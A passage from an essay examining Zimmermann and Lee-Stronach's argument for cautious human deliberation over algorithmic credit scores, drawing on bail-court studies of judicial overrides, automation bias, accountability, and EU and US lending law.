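The officer should also ask what is at stake for Rosa and Victor, and whether a refusal would affect them differently. If she is reasonably certain that structural injustice has made Rosa relevantly different from Victor, by some plausible conception of creditworthiness, then Rosa should get a more lenient rate. This advice doesn't separate how injustice has contributed to an applicant's risk from how much a refusal would hurt the applicant. Usually both considerations will favour Rosa. But if Victor were about to lose his home and Rosa were not, the first would favour Rosa and the second would favour Victor, and Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach don't explain how to weigh them.

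Finally, the officer has to examine herself. She may have biases that keep her from seeing what justice requires, or she may be too uncertain to judge whether Rosa and Victor are alike. If she can't tell how far injustice has disadvantaged Rosa compared with Victor, she should suspend belief about Rosa and adopt a blanket rule of giving her the benefit of the doubt. The rule is meant to counteract old, unjust assumptions that people like Rosa will default. Meanwhile the officer should look for more information, and weigh its moral value against harms such as invading Rosa's privacy.

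Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach don't specify the blanket rule. The company might, for example, accept applicants from redlined districts up to a 12% risk while keeping the 10% limit for everyone else. Rosa would then get a loan and Victor would not. For every hundred loans at the new limit, the company should expect about twelve defaults, up from ten at the old one. The rule may be temporary, but a mortgage can last thirty years, and the company can't easily withdraw Rosa's loan if it later learns that injustice had little to do with her risk. It could more easily reverse a refusal, provided the house is still for sale.

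### When caution overrides the maxim

Caution can conflict with the Like Cases Maxim when substantive justice clearly requires similar treatment for people who differ descriptively. In such cases, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach write, responding cautiously to new information will usually matter more than strictly following the maxim. They cite the legal scholar Frederick Schauer on the statement that "all men are created equal". Those who wrote it knew that some people are smarter or fitter than others, and meant that people should be treated as equals anyway.

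This may not be a conflict, because Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach also hold that people judge which cases are alike in light of moral principles. Two applicants who look different on paper may therefore be morally equivalent, and treating them alike would comply with the maxim. The blanket rule creates a clearer conflict. Suppose that Rosa's neighbour Neil has the same score because he gambles. The rule benefits him too. Rosa and Neil are different cases even by a standard sensitive to injustice, but the officer treats them alike because she hasn't yet found out why either of them is a risk.

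Neil's loan also shows how Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach depart from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. They agree with him that a higher-order theory of justice can justify exceptions to the maxim. But on their reading, Dworkin allows only exceptions based on the axioms of a pure theory of justice, while they also allow exceptions for pragmatic, context-dependent reasons. Presumably no axiom of justice entitles gamblers to easier credit, but there may be a good practical reason for a rule that happens to give it to some of them. Allowing such exceptions gives up some of the predictability that made the maxim valuable, though publishing the rule would restore much of it.

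### Delay, bias and inaction

If structural injustice affects nearly every decision, officers will have to be cautious about nearly every output, and may never get through their work. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach call this the Caution Paralysis Worry. They reply that where injustice is entrenched, procedural injustice on a massive scale is far worse than inefficiency. They also find it plausible that decision-makers' biases align with background injustice more often than they oppose it. If so, they argue, jumping to conclusions is morally worse than suspending belief.

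The first part of the reply takes delay too lightly. Delay also harms applicants, and those with the least money may be the least able to wait. Sandy, the single mother in Young's story, needed housing immediately. The blanket rule answers the worry better because it lets an officer approve Rosa today and investigate later.

The premise about bias is plausible for a society with a long history of discrimination. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach support it only briefly, noting that biases of this kind can also affect people whom injustice disadvantages. They refer to work on adaptive preferences, where people come to want only what they can expect to get, and on double consciousness, where people see themselves through the eyes of a society that looks down on them. But the premise doesn't show that officers should deliberate more. An officer who accepts every score without thinking passes on whatever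 injustice the score reflects, but her own biases have little effect on the result until she starts to deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Albright's finding that judges with discretion over bail more often overrode recommendations against cash bail when the defendant was Black. If most deciders are biased in this direction, there is a stronger case for a rule that fixes in advance who gets the benefit of the doubt than for leaving each officer to reflect.

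Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach also consider the objection that too much caution would preserve injustice. An officer who sets Rosa's application aside has made a choice that leaves her without a mortgage. They answer that suspending belief doesn't rule out intervening, as long as the officer keeps the decision under review. A lender could change its rules to approve more members of disadvantaged groups, or at least treat refusals as very open to revision. The first option is much better for lending, because a refusal that the lender might revise next year is little use to someone buying a house now.

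Being cautious only about some people carries a related danger. Basu considers the worry that walking on "epistemic eggshells" around members of disadvantaged groups, while judging everyone else freely, may compound the wrong done to them. If Rosa has to answer questions about her childcare and her neighbourhood while Victor gets a decision in minutes, the lender has given her another burden by being cautious. Lenders could reduce this burden by using information they already have and making further questions optional.

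### Judgement about rules and judgement about cases

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach address their questions to an officer with particular applicants in front of her. One could accept their reasons for human judgement but object that people should exercise it when setting a rule, not every time they apply it. Suppose a committee spends six months studying how redlining and a lack of childcare affect default. It adopts a higher risk limit for applicants with certain histories, and software applies the rule to every applicant. The committee has deliberated about structural injustice, probably with better evidence than Frank would have on a busy afternoon. An officer who follows the result is relying on the committee's reasons for treating the output as decisive, so she isn't relying purely on the output.

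The best reply is that no committee can anticipate every case. Its categories may miss someone like Ana, for whom a refusal interacts with disadvantages elsewhere in her life, and social conditions may change after it finishes its work. So somebody must be able to notice when the rule doesn't fit. This is a good reason for appeals, exceptions and regular reviews, but it doesn't require an officer to deliberate from scratch about every applicant. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach could accept this arrangement, because their blanket rule and their suggestion that lenders alter decision rules both already involve judgement about kinds of cases.

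They have another reason to accept it, since case-by-case leniency may itself treat like cases differently. Suppose each officer, deciding independently, would offer easier terms to 70% of applicants in Rosa's position. Two such applicants who see different officers will get different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), although the model would have treated them identically. Applicants who can explain their history well, or who remind the officer of herself, may do better than others with an equal claim. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach could answer that consistency has little value when a lender consistently ignores something that matters. They could also require officers to record their reasons and compare decisions, but the more the company does to make its officers agree, the closer it comes to having a rule.

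A lenient loan can also harm the person it is meant to help. Rosa's 12% risk is real whatever its cause, and if she defaults she may lose her savings and her home and find it harder to borrow again. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's best answer is the question about options, because the lender could offer her a lower rate than the standard loan's. That would reduce her payments and might make default less likely.

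Loi and colleagues would help patients with unstable housing complete their treatment instead of withholding it, but this help can't restore a drug's effect in patients with diabetes. Similarly, a lender may be able to match Rosa's payments to her irregular wages, but it can't provide childcare across a whole district, and the risk remains where the lender can't change the cause. Rosa may still reasonably want the loan, since about eighty-eight in a hundred borrowers like her will repay. Refusing her for her own protection would take that choice away from her. The officer should at least tell her how high the risk is and what she would lose by defaulting.

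## Whether human review and current law can supply that caution

In their abstract, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach describe the deliberation that justice requires as "uniquely available to human agents", with an exception for trustworthy artificial general intelligence if it ever exists. This is a claim about what people are able to do, and a loan officer with a score in front of her and forty files to finish may not do it. Whether software could deliberate this way is a separate question.

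People can deliberate in this way. Asking the questions that Omar, the careful loan officer, asked about Victor's score requires time and a decent file but no special talent. How people behave once they have a score is an empirical question, and some of the best evidence comes from American bail courts, where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and are free to override it.

### What judges do with a risk score

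In Kentucky, a judge first decides on bail within 24 hours of an arrest and has only a few minutes to do so. From June 2011, a state law required judges to consider a risk score based on a checklist. For example, a defendant got seven points for a new charge while another case was pending, and two for having no verified local address. Release without money bail became the default for anyone with fewer than 14 points, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it.

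Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, analysed 383,080 bail decisions about male defendants, made by 563 judges between July 2009 and June 2013. Judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and differences in risk level didn't explain why. This was partly because judges in whiter counties adopted the new default more readily. Among low-risk defendants, differences between judges explained most of the change. Among moderate-risk defendants, a gap remained even when the same judge decided in the same month. Albright treated this as suggestive evidence that judges read the same score differently depending on the defendant's race.

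Megan Stevenson, who studied the same reform, put more weight on geography. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2026) quotes her finding that Black and white defendants within a county saw similar increases in release. If she is right, perhaps few judges applied the default unequally. But a man who stays in jail because of where he was arrested is still treated differently from someone with the same score in another county.

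Overrides also limited the reform's effect. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that release rates for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%, whereas full compliance would have raised them by 37 points.

None of this shows whether the judges had good reasons. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic city to test whether overrides make decisions more accurate. They compared each judge with a rule that releases the same share of defendants strictly by score. In a hypothetical example, a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of them miss court or get arrested again. If releasing the 700 with the lowest scores would have led to only 100 such cases, the judge's overrides did harm. But the judge detained some of those 700, so nobody knows what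 they would have done if released. Because cases reach judges more or less at random, Angelova and colleagues could estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges released.

In a 2025 study in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by flipping a coin. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

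The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so they seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a violent crime while on release. In a survey, they attached far more importance to race and other demographic factors, while the better judges stressed mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

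These results concern predictive accuracy. That is a reasonable measure for bail, where judges must by law consider only the risk of misconduct, but it could make a just loan officer look incompetent. Suppose a lender can make a fixed number of loans, and Omar gives Rosa, whose default risk is 12%, a loan that would otherwise have gone to someone with a 9% risk. The lender should expect more defaults, even if Omar's choice is the just one. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, describe a general form of this problem, omitted payoff bias, in which an algorithm predicts one outcome but the person deciding properly cares about several. In sentencing, for example, remorse and culpability matter as well as the risk of reoffending. Narayanan points out that judges often override scores because they think young defendants are less culpable, and an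 accuracy test would count some of those overrides as mistakes.

The bail results still count against Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach. A judge who detains someone because of a violent case heard the day before isn't correcting for structural injustice. People who misjudge risk this badly probably aren't good at the harder task of judging how far injustice explains it, either. Loan officers may do better, since they can take longer and can telephone the applicant. The best judges also behaved much as "Proceed with Caution" recommends. They were more likely to order treatment or counselling instead of money bail, so they considered options beyond release and detention, and Angelova and colleagues found their overrides fairer as well as more accurate. An employer could look for people like this or train others to decide as they do, but it can't assume that whoever it puts in the job will decide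 this well.

### Trusting the score too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system despite available contrary evidence. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a weak form, in which someone follows the system without looking at contrary evidence that is easy to get, from a strong form, in which she has seen the evidence and follows the system anyway. They associate the weak form with negligence and the strong form with deference, because in the latter she treats the system as having more authority than everything else she knows.

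Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach cite a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that wasn't on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. A quarter of those using a traditional checklist made the same error.

Suppose Rosa's file contains a letter in which a former employer explains that she left because her childcare closed. If Frank refuses her without opening the letter, he shows weak automation bias. If he reads it, sees that it bears on her case and still refuses her because he assumes the score must be right, he shows strong automation bias. If there is no letter and nothing else in the file counts against refusal, he shows neither, since Jovchevski and colleagues hold that automation bias requires contrary evidence. Yet he would still be doxastically negligent if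 he never asked whether the score settled the matter. So even successful measures against automation bias would leave part of the paper's problem unsolved, because the file often lacks the relevant information about injustice.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong automation bias also interferes with the operator's autonomy and with her duty to exercise judgement when the stakes are high. They recommend design features that add friction, including "reflection machines" that prompt users to think again. In lending, an officer might see a question about what explains a gap in employment before she can confirm a refusal, although she could learn to click through it.

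They also discuss the opposite error, algorithm aversion, where people reject advice from a system that outperforms them, often after seeing it make a mistake. The bail judges frequently overrode recommendations, mostly for the worse, so excessive trust was not their main problem. Telling such people to doubt the score more could produce more bad overrides. In child welfare, however, some researchers have found that caseworkers' overrides narrow racial disparities. Advice to be cautious therefore needs to specify what the officer should find out, as Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's questions do, and somebody needs to check the results.

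### Who answers for a mistake

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach say very little about accountability, remarking only that a score may seem to let the decision-maker "shirk responsibility for error" ("computer says no"). Later research on Kentucky suggests that a recommendation to be lenient can also protect the decision-maker from blame.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the effect of a score from the effect of the recommendation attached to it. Kentucky judges had access to risk scores before the June 2011 reform, and by Albright's estimate they used them in about 80% of cases. The reform added a recommendation against money bail for low and moderate scores. This increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off, although it should have made no difference if judges cared only about the prediction. Lenient bail also rose by about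 15 percentage points for people with only misdemeanour charges and no risk factors, whose risk was obviously low without any score.

Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame if things go wrong. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. The recommendation came from the state legislature, and some judges may have followed it because they thought they should respect its policy. An earlier version, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2024), also found that Black defendants gained less from lenient recommendations than white defendants with identical scores. Judges in racially mixed places may have felt the recommendation gave them less political cover.

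Closer public scrutiny doesn't obviously help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Afterwards they returned to normal, and misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges deferred to the recommendations because they feared the consequences of releasing the wrong person.

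A loan officer has a similar incentive. If Omar approves Rosa and she defaults, the company has a record of his bad loan, but if Frank refuses her and she would have repaid, nobody finds out. Ludwig and Mullainathan discuss this gap in the data as an obstacle to evaluating algorithms, since courts observe the behaviour only of people they release. The gap is also an obstacle to accountability, because an officer who answers only for visible mistakes has a reason to refuse whenever the score permits it.

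Kentucky's law required judges to give reasons only when they departed from the default. If a lender copied this rule, its officers would have to do more work to depart from a score than to follow it. A lender could instead ask officers to justify some refusals that follow the score, and have a colleague review a sample of them. It could also approve a few borderline applicants at random to learn how many repay, though this would make some loans depend on luck. These measures would make it harder for Frank and his employer to blame the model for a wrong refusal, but they would not settle who is morally responsible for it, and the paper offers no theory of that.

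### Whether a machine could deliberate

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's argument that predictive systems can't discover new options doesn't apply to a language model that can read Rosa's letter, ask her about childcare and compare several sets of loan terms.

Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), make a broader case against handing over such decisions, arguing that decisions about people involve emotion and moral judgement, which machines can't currently incorporate and perhaps never will. They also argue that automation pushes decisions towards whatever is easy to quantify, such as the length of an employment gap rather than the reason for it. They are just as doubtful about combining people with machines, because people often review algorithmic output badly. The point about quantification applies less to systems that work with ordinary language. The point about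 emotion depends on whether a decision-maker must feel something about Rosa's situation or only give it the right weight.

Narayanan offers a more practical standard, a "street-level algorithm" that would do the work of a front-line official. It would remember earlier dealings with an applicant, explain its decisions, correct faulty data on appeal and advise people it had turned down. When a case didn't fit the policy, it would adapt the policy or pass the case to a person. In August 2025, he thought such systems weren't close, partly because language models could sound as if they understood a policy better than they did. Models have improved considerably since then, so his list of abilities is now more useful than his timeline. A lender could test a system against the list, for example by giving it pairs of applicants like Rosa and Victor and checking whether it asks about the causes of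 their risk. The lender would also need to check that the system's stated reasons affected its decisions.

Even if a system passed and reached the same verdicts as Omar in every case, Rosa could still object that no person had considered her application. Her objection is about standing, meaning who is entitled to decide, so showing that the verdicts are good doesn't answer it. She may think that anyone who can refuse her a home should be able to understand what the refusal means to her, and should have to answer for it. The objection is strongest where a decision expresses a community's judgement of someone, as a criminal sentence does. It seems weaker for a mortgage, since many borrowers would happily let software approve them. In either case, the authority belongs to an institution, which can't hand over to software its duty to answer for the result.

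Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach base their case for requiring a human being on the ability to reason morally, as their exception for future AI shows. Their case therefore gets weaker as machines get better at moral reasoning. Someone who wants a person to decide no matter how good machines become needs an argument about who has the standing to decide, and the paper doesn't give one.

### What the law requires

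European law comes closest to requiring human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If a lender relies on the contract or consent exception, the applicant can still demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

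The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to let companies avoid the rule by having an employee sign every refusal. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had supplied a score to a lender, which then refused a loan. The court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The ruling concerned an outside agency, but its reasoning also makes it risky for a lender to rely on Frank's signature alone. Still, Article 22 would give Rosa a reviewer without specifying what the reviewer must consider. A reviewer who recalculated her 12%, confirmed it and listened to her objection might well satisfy the law.

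The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more specific about oversight. It classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Companies that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems like credit scoring. The rules would ensure that Frank can override the score, but they don't require him to ask whether injustice explains it. Narayanan raised the possibility that companies would respond to the Act with "compliance theater".

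In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal, but it doesn't require a human to review the decision. Rosa might learn that the lender refused her because of gaps in her employment, but the Act doesn't oblige anyone to consider why the gaps are there.

The Act also restricts how a cautious lender may use the answer. Mortgage lenders generally have to ask applicants about race and sex so that regulators can monitor the lenders, but they normally may not use either to decide whom to approve or on what terms. A lender may therefore know that Rosa is a Black woman, and may treat missing childcare as a mitigating circumstance for everyone, but it can't give her a lower rate because of her race. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach note that American constitutional law already lets institutions consider protected attributes in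 a few narrow cases, citing a 2016 Supreme Court decision about university admissions. They argue that the law should allow a significantly larger class of exceptions where algorithms are involved.

American policy has since moved the other way. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral rule can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes one group without sufficient justification. This gives lenders a reason to examine inputs like zip codes. In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give enforcement of the doctrine low priority. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The proposal would also stop for-profit lenders from using race or sex to define special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. These programmes have been among the few lawful ways to do something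 like what the paper recommends.

In the EU, the GDPR also tightly limits automated decisions based on data about racial or ethnic origin. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This would help an auditor discover that a model disadvantages a group, but it wouldn't help an officer understand how injustice has affected a particular applicant.

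### Judging the institution, and deciding whether to automate

Perhaps it is a mistake to expect so much of the officer. Narayanan argues that fairness is a property of a whole decision-making system, including the organisation that runs it and the society around it, and that an algorithm's statistical properties reveal little about whether the system is fair. Journalists found that one hiring tool scored the same video much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that did this equally to every racial group could pass an audit for bias, even though applicants' prospects would still depend on the furniture behind them.

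Narayanan thinks many of the worst harms come from missing procedural protections such as explanations and appeals. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud without giving them a proper chance to appeal, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. Companies resist such protections because staffing them reduces the savings from automation. Narayanan has also observed vendors promising full automation and then, when errors appear, pointing to fine print that makes a human responsible for the final decision. The employee who is nominally the reviewer then takes the blame for a system that her employer bought so that she wouldn't have to spend time on each case.

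Like Narayanan, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach look beyond the algorithm, but they differ from him over who should decide what justice requires. Narayanan discusses a system Amazon used to choose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery, which left out Black residents far more often than white ones. He considers the result unjust, but asks how much of the country's history Amazon must remedy and who should decide that. His answer is democratic politics, whereas the paper's questions leave much of this to whoever handles the case. If Omar gives Rosa a cheaper loan because of redlining, other borrowers or the company's owners pay for it, and none of them chose him to decide this. A public rule would have more legitimacy, but voters may refuse to adopt one, and Narayanan notes that redistribution is unpopular in the United States. Until they do, someone still has to decide about Rosa, and a person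 who follows the score is also choosing who pays.

An institution can also decide not to use an algorithm, and Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that this may be better. Narayanan describes a study in which Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. They concluded from the answers that even short detention is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify anyone dangerous enough to justify it. If they are right, a court should stop using scores to detain people, even if its judges deliberate carefully.

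The case is different for a mortgage company, which has to choose among applicants somehow. Without a model, it might rely on loan officers whose decisions vary as much as judges' do. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that release rates in New York City differed by nearly 25 percentage points between the most and least lenient fifths of judges. They also cite a study in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. Removing the algorithm could therefore make the treatment of similar applicants less consistent. But a lender could also use a simple published rule, or spend less on prediction and more on loans. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, a welfare programme does more good by expanding access than by identifying the neediest more precisely. Under those conditions, a public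 lender might help Rosa most by offering cheaper loans to more people, including some who need them less than she does.
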